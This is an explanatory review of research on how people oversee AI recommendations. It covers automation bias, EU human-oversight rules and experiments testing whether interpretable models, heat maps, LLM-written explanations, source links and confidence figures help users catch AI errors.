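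Simple warnings have helped somewhat. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, repeated the tissue-sample task and told some participants that the AI was wrong 20% of the time and others that it was right 80% of the time. Both statements describe the same accuracy, but people who heard about the errors followed bad advice less and picked up less of the AI's bias. A general warning about errors and bias also helped. In the last experiment, though, people with the warning and the AI still made more mistakes than people with no AI.

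### What human-oversight rules assume

European law relies on people to catch such problems. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, which include many of those used in hiring, lending and public services, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the system's output. These rules were due to apply on August 2, 2026. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

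The article assumes that people who can overrule a biased recommendation will do so. The professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' study had the information and power to do that, but they also had their employer's interests to consider and preferences of their own, and they overrode the fair AI partly to suit those preferences. The judges in Kentucky also had full authority to overrule their tool, and they used that authority less generously for Black defendants.

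Overseers also see one case at a time, so they can miss discrimination, which often shows only in the totals. An official in the release example could give a plausible reason for each of the 120 overrides in group B and never learn that colleagues were overruling the tool half as often in group A. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore recommend that organisations monitor final decisions for bias and review overrides, as well as checking the software.

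In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examines 41 such policies and argues that they can make matters worse, because the promise of a human check makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms. He would require an agency to show evidence that its form of oversight works before it uses an algorithm. This standard is demanding, and an agency that applied it only to algorithms might keep an unaided process that is even less fair. The evidence should therefore also compare decisions made with the tool to those people make without it.

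Vicente and Matute point out that current legislation doesn't define adequate supervision. An agency could test its own staff's supervision by giving them past cases with known outcomes, some with deliberately biased recommendations, and comparing the final selection and error rates for each group.

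## What explanations and interpretable models change

Designers have tried two ways to help people recognise bad advice. One is to build an interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to follow how its inputs produce its output. The other is to keep a complex model and show an explanation with each recommendation, meaning some information about why the model gave it.

### What the user sees

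Some interpretable models are points systems short enough to memorise, and others are formulas. An invented formula for the price of a flat might be $1,000 per square foot of floor area, plus $300,000 per bathroom, minus $200,000. A flat of 726 square feet with one bathroom would then cost $826,000. Because the formula is the whole model, a buyer who reads it knows everything that went into the price.

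Nobody can directly follow how a neural network reads an X-ray, so software has to generate an explanation afterwards. One common method makes small changes to the input, such as removing words from a review, records how the output changes and fits a simple formula to the results. The formula approximates how the model behaves for inputs close to the original. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, point out that such approximations can be incomplete, imprecise or even misleading.

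Explanations come in several forms. Feature weights show how far each input raised or lowered the result, so a car buyer might see that low mileage raised the price estimate and the car's age lowered it. For text, the program usually highlights the words with the largest weights. For images, a heat map colours the regions that most affected the output. An explanation by example shows cases from the model's training data, so a doctor choosing a dose might see earlier patients in a similar condition.

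Explanations are meant to help users reject advice that rests on bad reasons. For example, a heat map that highlights a patient's collarbone should make a doctor doubt a model's diagnosis of pneumonia. The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

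### Understanding a model and catching its mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested interpretable models in four experiments with 3,800 laypeople, who estimated the selling prices of New York flats with a model's help. They all saw the same flats, the same eight facts about each and the same predicted prices. Only the presentation of the model differed. The model appeared to use either two of the facts or all eight, and participants saw either its formula or just its output.

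In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict for a flat, saw the real prediction and then gave their own estimate. The first ten flats were ordinary, but the last two were odd, such as one with three bathrooms in 726 square feet, and the model priced them badly. The invented formula above would fail in the same way, valuing that flat at $1,426,000 because it adds $600,000 for two more bathrooms whatever the flat's size. A person who can read the formula ought to be able to see the problem.

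People who saw the two-fact formula were better at predicting the model's output, but they didn't follow the model significantly more closely when doing so would have helped them. People who saw a formula were also worse at correcting the model's large mistakes than people who saw none. The second experiment repeated the first with prices scaled down to typical US levels, and the results were similar.

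In the third experiment, participants estimated each price before they saw the model, and the formula did no detectable harm. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two possible reasons for the harm in the earlier experiments. People may have anchored on their own guess of the model's price, which was closest to the model's inflated figure when they could see a simple formula. Or the formula may have given them so much to read that they overlooked how strange the flat was. The fourth experiment dropped the guessing step and the harm returned, so anchoring on the guess can't be the whole reason. The harm disappeared when a message pointed out that a flat was unusual, which supports the second reason. Such a message is only possible if the software recognises unusual cases, and it wouldn't prevent mistakes on ordinary ones.

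The participants were laypeople who saw twelve flats in the first experiment. A professional valuer who used one formula for years might learn where it fails. An engineer or regulator can also read an interpretable model's formula and find its faults before anyone relies on it, a use the experiments didn't test. But participants' ability to predict the model was a poor guide to whether they would catch its errors.

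### Why earlier results looked better

The evidence for explaining complex models once seemed stronger, since several experiments had found that people decided more accurately with explanations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) looked at eight of those studies in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* and noticed that the AI alone had been more accurate than the person and AI together in every one.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
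|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Guessing income category | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Judging nutrition | 46% | 75% | 74% |
| House prices (average error) | $331,000 | $200,000 | $232,000 |

When an AI is right on 87% of the reviews and people do barely better than chance, an explanation can raise their scores just by persuading them to agree with the AI more often. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* is a more extreme example. Its experiment included only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, so an explanation that was merely persuasive would have succeeded there too.

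Bansal and colleagues then ran experiments with 1,626 people in which the AI was about as accurate as the participants. The tasks were to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive, and to answer the law-school admission questions that Guo and colleagues later reanalysed. Participants earned more for correct answers and were told after each answer whether it was right. One group saw the AI's recommendation and a confidence score, and other groups also saw an explanation.

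On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and the AI scored 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw the most influential words highlighted scored 88%. The pattern was similar on the other tasks. People with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but no form of explanation significantly improved their scores further.

Explaining the recommended answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, a difference the averages did not show. Book reviews were a partial exception, because explanations raised accuracy by 5% on the reviews the AI got wrong. Most people could already get those reviews right on their own, and Bansal and colleagues suspect that seeing the AI make obvious mistakes taught participants to rely on it less.

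Better explanations didn't solve the problem either. Explanations written or selected by a human expert didn't significantly improve overall accuracy, and neither did showing the case for the second-best answer whenever the AI was unsure. But participants liked the combination. On the law-school questions, 63% of those who had it called the AI's help useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only the AI's confidence.

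### Clinicians and a biased model

Explanations may work better for other people than for crowd workers reading beer reviews. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Each read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. Without AI, they were right about 73% of the time.

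Some cases came with ratings from a standard AI model, and others with ratings from models that the researchers had trained to be biased. One of these biased models gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw heat maps. For the age-biased model, the heat maps highlighted features such as low bone density, which is a sign of age but has nothing to do with pneumonia.

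| Change in accuracy from 73% | Ratings only | Ratings and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | about −9 points |

The heat maps recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost to the biased models, and Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, reports that this improvement was not statistically significant. The true benefit could be somewhat larger or zero.

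Sarah Jabbour says a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it means. A bright patch over the ribs shows which part of the image affected the output. The doctor still has to work out that the model is estimating age, and then that its rating is worthless. Even that wouldn't settle the diagnosis, since an 82-year-old may well have pneumonia. But a doctor who realized the rating was worthless could disregard it and go back to being right 73% of the time. On average, the clinicians stayed well below that.

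Heat maps also did little to improve neurosurgeons' accuracy with an AI that had not been deliberately impaired. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant, and it could have come from looking at the scans again, since the conditions came one after another.

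In Jabbour's experiment, the heat maps accurately depicted a bad model. Explanations can also be wrong when the advice is right, and a user who rejects the advice because of a bad explanation then rejects a correct answer. Katelyn Morrison and colleagues (2024) studied this with 136 people who identified bird species. Incorrect explanations and participants' level of expertise both affected how much participants relied on the AI and how well they performed with it. The team warns that explanations can deceive users.

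### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people over-rely on AI more by choice than because of the hard-to-control mental habits, such as anchoring, that many researchers blame. A user can accept the advice, do the task alone, or use the explanation to check the advice. People weigh the effort each option takes against its likely benefit, often without being aware of it.

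A simplified version of the argument fits in one line. Suppose the AI is wrong with probability *p*, and avoiding a mistake is worth *r* to the user. Checking then gains *p* × *r* on average, if it always catches the error. Let *t* be the effort of doing the task alone and *c* the effort of checking with the explanation, both in the same units as the reward. The explanation prevents over-reliance when

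*c* < *p* × *r* < *t*

If the effort of doing the task, *t*, is smaller than the gain, the user does the task and would have caught the error without an explanation. If the effort of checking the advice with the explanation, *c*, is larger than the gain, the user accepts the advice without checking. Vasconcelos and colleagues think earlier experiments found no benefit because *c* and *t* were nearly equal. In a reading-comprehension test, for instance, following the AI's argument takes about as much effort as reading the passage.

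Five studies with 731 people tested the idea using mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI named one of them and was right 80% of the time. In the main explanation, a highlighted line traced the AI's route from the start to the exit. When the AI was wrong, the line went through a wall, so participants could check the answer by following the line. Small mazes were 10 squares across, medium ones 25 and large ones 50.

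| Change | Over-reliance |
|---|---|
| Medium mazes instead of small ones, no explanation | Rose |
| Route highlighted, small mazes | No difference |
| Route highlighted, medium mazes | No clear difference |
| Route highlighted, large mazes | Fell |
| Route highlighted instead of written out ("left, up, right"), medium and large mazes | Fell |
| Bonus of 50 cents per correct maze instead of 1 cent, large mazes | Fell |

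Written directions worked no better than no explanation, although they contained the same route. The user had to trace them through the maze word by word, which is hardly easier than solving it. The bonus changes how much the user gains by checking. With an AI that is wrong a fifth of the time, checking is worth 10 cents on average when the bonus is 50 cents and a fifth of a cent when the bonus is 1 cent. The result agrees with the film-question experiments, where paying people for accuracy made them consult the AI less.

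In another version, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall. Only 15 participants saw this version, and none of them accepted a wrong answer. A final study measured how much people valued the explanations. They could earn 100 credits for doing a maze with only the AI's answer, or fewer credits for doing it with the explanation, and the study adjusted the offer until they were indifferent. People gave up about 17 more credits for an explanation on medium mazes than on small ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for a written one.

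The comparisons involving written directions are weaker because the researchers recruited those participants later and compared them with people from the first study, so explanations weren't randomly assigned. The bonus study is more convincing because the same people worked under both bonuses. The researchers had also predicted a benefit on medium mazes that didn't appear. They suggest that those mazes weren't hard enough, which is plausible, but researchers could explain away almost any failed prediction this way unless someone measures the effort independently. The same problem applies to their interpretation of Bansal and colleagues' results, which is that the reviews were too easy for explanations to matter and the arguments about law-school questions were too hard to follow.

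Effort doesn't easily explain why clinicians followed the biased model. Looking at a heat map takes a second or two, far less than working out why a patient can't breathe, and a missed diagnosis matters more than 50 cents. Perhaps the clinicians didn't try very hard, since they were judging written cases and no patient could be harmed. But the heat map was also harder to verify than the highlighted route, because anyone can check that a route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a doctor can't confirm pneumonia from a patch of colour, however long they study it.

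### Explanations that let users verify the answer

This difference is central to Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2024). They argue that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets the user verify the AI's answer. Describing the AI's reasoning is not enough. For example, knowing that a model gave great weight to a car's mileage doesn't tell a buyer what the car is worth. They add that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever form the explanation takes. If so, designers can't expect the success with mazes to carry over to most diagnoses or hiring decisions.

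The argument is slightly overstated. An explanation that verifies nothing can still be useful if it shows that the advice should be disregarded, as the heat maps of bones did in principle. In practice, the clinicians made little use of this information, so the exception may not matter much.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people with some experience of buying used cars judged whether the asking prices in German advertisements were reasonable. The AI, GPT-5.1, based its overall verdict on the photographs and the technical details together. Half the participants also saw two partial verdicts, one from the photographs alone and one from the details alone. Separately, half saw short written reasons. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time, both when the partial verdicts agreed and when they disagreed.

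They expected that disagreement would put people on their guard. Instead, the partial verdicts changed behaviour only when they agreed.

| | Overall verdict only | With partial verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Partial verdicts agree: right advice followed | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Partial verdicts agree: wrong advice overruled | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Partial verdicts disagree: right advice followed | 68.8% | 69.4% |
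| Partial verdicts disagree: wrong advice overruled | 46.2% | 46.7% |

Participants took agreement between the two partial verdicts as confirmation. That was a reasonable guess, because two sources that agree are often right, and nobody had told them that agreement meant nothing here or given them feedback that would have shown it. They may still have given it too much weight. Both verdicts came from the same model and could share the same mistaken assumptions, so their agreement was weaker evidence than agreement between two independent valuers.

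The written reasons also made people follow the AI more. With them, participants followed correct advice 74.6% of the time rather than 69.9%. They overruled wrong advice 37.7% of the time rather than 40.0%, though that difference could be due to chance. The reasons made final decisions about 3 percentage points more accurate. People with neither addition were right 61.8% of the time, and people with both were right 66.9% of the time. All groups would have scored higher, at 75%, by accepting every AI verdict. As in the studies that Bansal and colleagues criticised, accuracy rose because people deferred more to an AI that was more accurate than they were.

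In a real system, disagreement between photographs and technical details might well indicate an error. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing partial verdicts only when they conflict, and explaining what the conflict means for the reliability of the advice. That would avoid the false reassurance, but nobody has tested whether it would help people catch more mistakes.

### Trust and responsibility

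Matschak and colleagues propose that explanations have two opposite effects. An explanation gives users something to examine, which should help them resist the AI's mistakes. But it also makes the AI look competent and makes users feel that the AI shares responsibility for the outcome, and both could make users less careful and so more likely to accept wrong advice.

In one experiment, 200 people judged whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000. They answered, saw the AI's recommendation, and could then change their answer. About half of them also saw feature weights. The AI was originally 98% accurate, but the researchers altered its inputs so that it was right only half the time. Afterwards, participants rated how transparent and competent the AI seemed and how responsible it was for the results. On average, each person switched from a right answer to a wrong one 1.0 times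 and from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times.

The researchers analysed the answers with a path model, a set of linked regressions that splits one relationship into several routes. They estimated the link between perceived transparency and harmful switching as follows.

| Route | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Direct | −0.255 |
| Through trust in the AI's competence | +0.211 |
| Through responsibility assigned to the AI | +0.217 |
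| Total | +0.173 |

People who found the AI more transparent made more harmful switches overall, even though the direct effect of perceived transparency on these was negative. They also made more helpful switches, but neither trust nor responsibility explained that increase.

The experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. It randomized who saw the feature weights but only measured how transparent participants found the AI. Participants gave these ratings after the task, so those who had often changed their minds may have rated the AI highly to justify doing so. The correlation between seeing an explanation and making harmful switches was only 0.105, too small to distinguish from zero with 200 people. The protective route is also doubtful, because it appears only when the model holds trust and responsibility constant, and trust is hard to separate from transparency when the two are so highly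 correlated (0.774). The proposed mechanism is sensible, but to confirm it researchers would have to change trust or responsibility directly, for example by telling some participants that they would have to defend their decisions.

### Do people look at explanations?

All of these accounts assume that people read the explanation. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 19 intensive-care physicians in a hospital's simulation suite. The physicians wore glasses that recorded their gaze. They examined a mannequin, read its chart and chose doses of intravenous fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then showed an AI's recommended doses, some of which were unsafe, and the physicians could then revise their own. The screen showed four explanations at once: similar cases from the training data, the importance of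 each input, the predicted risk of death and the model's estimate of how much better one dose was than another.

The physicians did look at the explanations, and each one received three to six times as much gaze as its size alone would predict. Unsafe recommendations made physicians look at the screen more, with an average of 962 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) instead of 704. Most of the increase went to the recommendation itself. Average fixations on an explanation rose from 75 to 94, which could be due to chance, but 19 physicians were too few to rule out a real increase.

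This suggests that the strange dose alerted the physicians, who knew from experience what a normal one looks like, and that they didn't clearly turn to the explanations to find out what had gone wrong. However, gaze data can't show how they interpreted the information. Their final doses of the blood-pressure drug were much further from the AI's recommendation when it was unsafe, but an unsafe dose is by design far from what a physician would choose anyway. Because every physician saw all four explanations together, the study can't show whether any explanation helped.

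The physicians' opinions of the explanations did not predict where they looked. On a scale from 0 to 4, they rated the usefulness of explanations in general at 3.2 and that of the similar cases at only 1.4, yet they looked at the similar cases most, relative to their size.

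## Written explanations, sources and stated uncertainty

A language model can explain a recommendation in ordinary sentences, for example by saying that a mole is suspicious because one half doesn't match the other. A heat map might colour the edge of the mole, but the reader would have to work out what the colour means. The written explanation also sounds like something a doctor would say.

A written explanation may have little to do with how the software reached its answer. Heat maps and feature weights come from calculations on the model that made the prediction, but a language model can write reasons for any answer, including a wrong one. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) calls an explanation plausible if people find it coherent and understandable, and faithful if it matches how the model actually decided. A user who sees only the text can't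 tell whether a plausible explanation is also faithful.

Some models write out their reasoning step by step, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps can influence the answer because they come first, but they may still misdescribe how the model reached it.

An explanation's faithfulness to the model's reasoning matters less to someone who only wants to know whether a mole is dangerous, because a sound argument is useful even if the model didn't use it to reach its answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) accordingly defines an explanation as the details that support an answer, without assuming anything about how the model arrived at it. On that view, written reasons help if users can tell good reasons from bad ones.

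### Four kinds of support for diagnosing skin disease

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared written explanations with older kinds in two experiments between March and September 2024. They posted their preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, in December 2025, and *Nature Medicine* published the final version in August 2026.

In the first experiment, 623 lay people had a short lesson on the warning signs of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and then judged whether each of 12 photographs showed melanoma or a nevus, an ordinary mole. An AI classifier also gave an answer for each photograph, and the researchers chose the photographs so that it was always right on 10 and wrong on 2. In the second experiment, 153 primary-care physicians entered up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 images of various skin diseases. The classifier for this harder task was right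 on about 79% of the images.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four kinds of support:

- the classifier's prediction and its confidence, with no explanation;
- a heat map;
- three similar images that carried the same diagnosis;
- a short written explanation by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images.

The classifier made the diagnoses, and the researchers gave each one to GPT-4V and asked for reasons based on the image. GPT-4V therefore gave reasons for melanoma whenever the classifier's answer was melanoma. In one case the classifier mislabelled an irregular but harmless mole as melanoma, and the explanation cited the mole's uneven shape, colour and border. Xu and colleagues found that the explanations rarely included signs of disease that were absent from the image, but often relied on signs that were only partly present or hard to see.

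Participants also differed in when they saw the AI's answer. Some diagnosed each image without the AI and then saw its answer. Others saw the answer together with the image, then reconsidered their diagnosis after the software had hidden the answer.

Lay people were right 69.7% of the time without AI and 75.8% with it. The table shows how much their accuracy changed, in percentage points.

| Support | All images | AI right | AI wrong |
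|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Written explanations helped the most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. The extra harm compared with showing the prediction alone was statistically significant. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department (Columbia DBMI) about the published version, gives the same two figures for written explanations, rounded to 13% and 21%.

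On average, lay people still did best with written explanations, because the classifier was right five times out of six. Compared with the prediction alone, a written explanation raised their accuracy by 4.8 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 when the AI was wrong. Written explanations therefore raise average accuracy whenever the AI is right more than 6.5 ÷ (4.8 + 6.5) = 58% of the time, if people respond to a less accurate AI in the same way. But lay people would have reached 83.3% accuracy by accepting every prediction, so their gain came from deferring to the AI, as in the studies that Bansal and colleagues criticised.

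The quality of the written explanations made little difference to lay people. Three dermatologists rated every explanation for correctness and informativeness. When the classifier was right but the explanation was poor, written explanations raised lay people's accuracy by 11.7 points more than heat maps did and by 9.2 points more than similar images did. Zewe reports in the MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing. When the classifier was wrong, written explanations made lay people's confidence a poorer guide to whether they were right.

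### How well did the physicians resist?

The physicians' results look different. Their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time without AI, and AI raised this by 21.5 points on average. The gain was largest with the prediction alone (25.8 points) and smallest with a written explanation (17.7 points), although that difference could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy changed by about two points at most, whatever support they had. Orson Xu interprets this to mean that physicians check an explanation against a diagnosis they already have in mind, whereas lay people use it to form an opinion.

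That may be true, but the accuracy figures are weak evidence for it. The physicians' task was so hard that their accuracy had little room to fall. If they were right on about 11.5% of the images that the AI got wrong, always following its advice would have lowered their accuracy on those images by only 11.5 points. Lay people started near 70%, so their accuracy could fall much further. A physician who replaced a wrong diagnosis with the AI's different wrong diagnosis would also be over-relying on it, but their accuracy would not change.

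Xu and colleagues gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students to separate the effect of expertise from that of task difficulty. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether or not it was right. The team also counted participants as "deferential" if they were right only on images that the AI got right, and found more of them among the students. This count has the same problem with hard tasks. Someone who ignores the AI and is right 11.5% of the time has a 78% chance of missing any two images that the AI also gets wrong, and could then be counted as deferential. The problem also affects the finding that deferential participants were less accurate before they saw any advice. Less accurate participants may well defer more, but they would also be counted as deferential more often because they make more mistakes.

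Written explanations helped the physicians judge their own answers. The correlation between their confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without AI, a statistically significant difference. The benefit remained when the AI was wrong. Physicians who are unsure for good reason can order a test or refer the patient, so judging their answers better could matter even if their first answers are no better. The experiment didn't measure what the physicians would have done next.

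Xu and colleagues trained the classifiers to perform about equally well on light and dark skin. With AI help, the gap in accuracy between skin tones fell from about 3 points to 1.7 among lay people and from 4.6 to 2.9 among physicians. The lay gap was statistically significant only without AI, but that doesn't establish that it shrank. The 95% confidence intervals, 0.9 to 5.7 points without AI and −0.7 to 4.1 with it, overlap considerably. The team suggests that the AI's accuracy explains why Groh's experiment found a wider gap among primary-care doctors. The gap widened with an AI that was right 47% of the time and narrowed with a more accurate one.

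The evidence on decision order is also weaker than press accounts imply. Columbia DBMI describes physicians who saw the AI's suggestion first as noticeably more likely to defer to it. In the preprint, order made no detectable difference to final accuracy in either experiment. The share of lay people who were deferential was 8.4 percentage points higher when the AI's suggestion came first, but this difference was not statistically significant. Among physicians, the largest rise was 19 points, in those given written explanations. That rise amounts to only three or four physicians, because the 153 in the study were split across eight combinations of support and order, with about 19 in each.

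The team lists further limits. Participants saw only an image, without the patient's history or a physical examination. Twelve images are too few to conclude much about any individual. GPT-4V was instructed to list only criteria it was certain of, which may have made its explanations sound more confident than a chatbot's would by default.

### Radiologists who saw the reasoning

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases, each with a short patient description and at least one scan. A control group worked without AI, and the others saw one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a differential diagnosis that listed five possible conditions in order of likelihood with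 a brief justification for each, or a chain of thought that led to a single diagnosis.

| | Diagnosis only | Five possibilities | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's own accuracy (first answer) | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over the control group | +5.0 points | +2.5 points | +12.2 points |
| Right diagnosis followed | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Wrong diagnosis followed | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

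The ranges in the last two rows depend on whether the explanation was correct. Only the chain of thought produced a statistically significant gain, and that gain was also significantly larger than the gain from either other format. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors.

The last row supports only part of that conclusion. Radiologists who saw the chain of thought followed wrong advice far less often than those who saw five possible diagnoses, but about as often as those who saw a diagnosis with no reasoning. They followed correct advice somewhat more often than that last group.

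The groups also received advice of different quality. GPT-4 was right on 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and on 15 when it gave only a diagnosis. One more right answer could raise a group's average by up to about 4.5 points, if nobody would have solved that case with wrong advice and about 90% followed the right advice. That is a large part of the 7.2-point difference between the two groups. The researchers tried to remove this advantage in two ways. When they adjusted statistically for whether the diagnosis and explanation were right, the chain-of-thought group still did better. When they kept only the cases on which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, chain of thought had no significant effect. They fairly point out that the second test discards the cases where the support could make the most difference, but the benefit of the reasoning itself remains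 uncertain.

The list of five possibilities did poorly when its first suggestion was wrong. The researchers suggest that a list looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of conditions that aren't on it. They also note that the list might work better with a more accurate model.

How far do the two studies really disagree? Neither shows professionals catching more of the AI's mistakes with written reasons than with the bare answer. The main difference is that reasons went with higher accuracy among the radiologists and, if anything, lower accuracy among the primary-care physicians. Several things could explain this:

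- The radiologists worked in their own specialty and had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. The physicians averaged six years in practice and were diagnosing skin diseases outside a specialist's clinic.
- The radiologists could compare the reasoning with the patient's age and symptoms as well as the scan. The physicians had one photograph.
- The chain of thought came before GPT-4's diagnosis and may have improved it. In the dermatology experiments, the explanation came after another model had already decided.
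- The chain of thought averaged 189 words, while GPT-4V had instructions to be as short as possible.

The second and third points seem the most important, because the radiologists had more to check and the advice was better. Expertise probably matters too. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists scored 79.9% with an AI's predictions and 82.7% when they also saw explanations. But 20 of them did worse with the explanations, so expertise doesn't guarantee that explanations will help. A proper test of these possibilities would give the same experts the same diagnoses with and without reasons.

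### Links and contradictions

Written explanations are easier to check when they come with something to compare them against. Kim and colleagues first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. The participants asked for sources and became suspicious when the answers contradicted themselves.

The team then ran an experiment with 308 people, who answered difficult questions with the help of prepared responses from a made-up language model. Each response gave a right or a wrong answer, with or without an explanation, and with or without links to sources.

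| Feature | Reliance on right answers | Reliance on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Rose | Rose |
| Links to sources | Rose, but less | Fell |

Links to sources therefore made people more discriminating, but explanations alone did not. Both features also made people more confident in their own answers and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. This is risky when the answer is wrong, because a follow-up question might have exposed the error.

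People opened at least one link in only 22–28% of cases, so it isn't obvious why the links helped. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, suggest that the benefit may come more from the credibility of the sources than from what they contain. That could explain why people accepted right answers more often. But if the links only made answers look credible, people should have accepted wrong answers more often too. It's more likely that people relied less on wrong answers because a minority clicked and found that the source disagreed. The researchers had also chosen good sources, whereas Kim and colleagues cite a human evaluation of AI search engines in which the responses often contained inaccurate sources and statements that the sources didn't support. Links like those might reassure people without helping them.

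People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contained a contradiction than when it contained none or when there was no explanation. For example, a response might state that Paris has hosted the Summer Olympics twice and then list 1900, 1924 and 2024. Anyone who notices the contradiction can tell that something is wrong without knowing the answer.

The evidence for this result is limited because only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. The language models had produced these contradictions naturally, so those three questions may have differed from the others in ways that also affected reliance. An explanation can also be consistent but false, like the one for the harmless mole, and a reader who looks only for contradictions will miss such errors. Kim and colleagues suggest highlighting contradictions for users, but this requires software that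 can find them reliably.

### Putting the evidence on the same screen

Warren and colleagues gave 208 people eight claims of the kind professional fact-checkers examine, such as the claim that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model, judged each claim true or false and showed a certainty percentage. Participants could open two documents it had used with one click, in the same window. They had up to five minutes to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or call for more research.

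One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, and another saw an explanation of what made the AI more or less certain. A third group saw no explanation.

| | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used a right verdict | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Used a wrong verdict | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
| Opened all the evidence | 57% | 55% | 83% |

The explanations did not significantly change how often people used the AI's verdicts, whether right or wrong. All three groups used right verdicts about twice as often as wrong ones. All but three participants opened at least one document, and participants cited the evidence more often than anything else as informing their decisions. This fits the effort account of Vasconcelos and colleagues, since opening a box in the same window takes less effort than following a link to another site.

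Participants who saw an explanation read less of the evidence. That may have been efficient, because the explanations quoted or summarised the relevant passages. Some participants also said the explanations helped them spot errors in the AI's reasoning. But reading less makes them depend on the software's choice of passages. Warren and colleagues warn that an explanation could mislead people by quoting evidence selectively, which readers would find harder to notice with longer documents.

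The experiment can't show that the evidence reduced over-reliance, since every group had access to it. The choice participants faced also differs from most decisions. "Do more research" requires no effort from a participant but would take a working fact-checker hours, and a participant could choose it without having noticed any error. People might accept more wrong verdicts if they had to spend time checking.

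The researchers did not name the documents' sources, so that people's opinions of particular outlets would not affect the results. Participants complained about this and looked for other signs of reliability. Some trusted evidence more if it contained statistics, which is a poor test because false claims can contain statistics too.

### What a confidence figure has to get right

Software can also show how likely its answer is to be right. These estimates are well calibrated if they match the results, so that, for example, about 90% of the answers given with 90% confidence are correct.

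Calibration alone doesn't make confidence figures useful. An AI that is right on 80 of 100 scans and shows 80% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but a doctor can't use the figure to decide which scans to check. The doctor could do so if the AI separated the scans into two groups and correctly showed lower confidence for the group where it makes more errors.

| AI's confidence | Scans | AI right | Doctor right without AI |
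|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 50 | 48 | 35 |
| 64% | 50 | 32 | 35 |

The AI is still right on 80 scans and still calibrated. But a doctor who follows it on the first 50 scans and relies on her own reading for the rest will get 48 + 35 = 83 right, more than she or the AI would alone.

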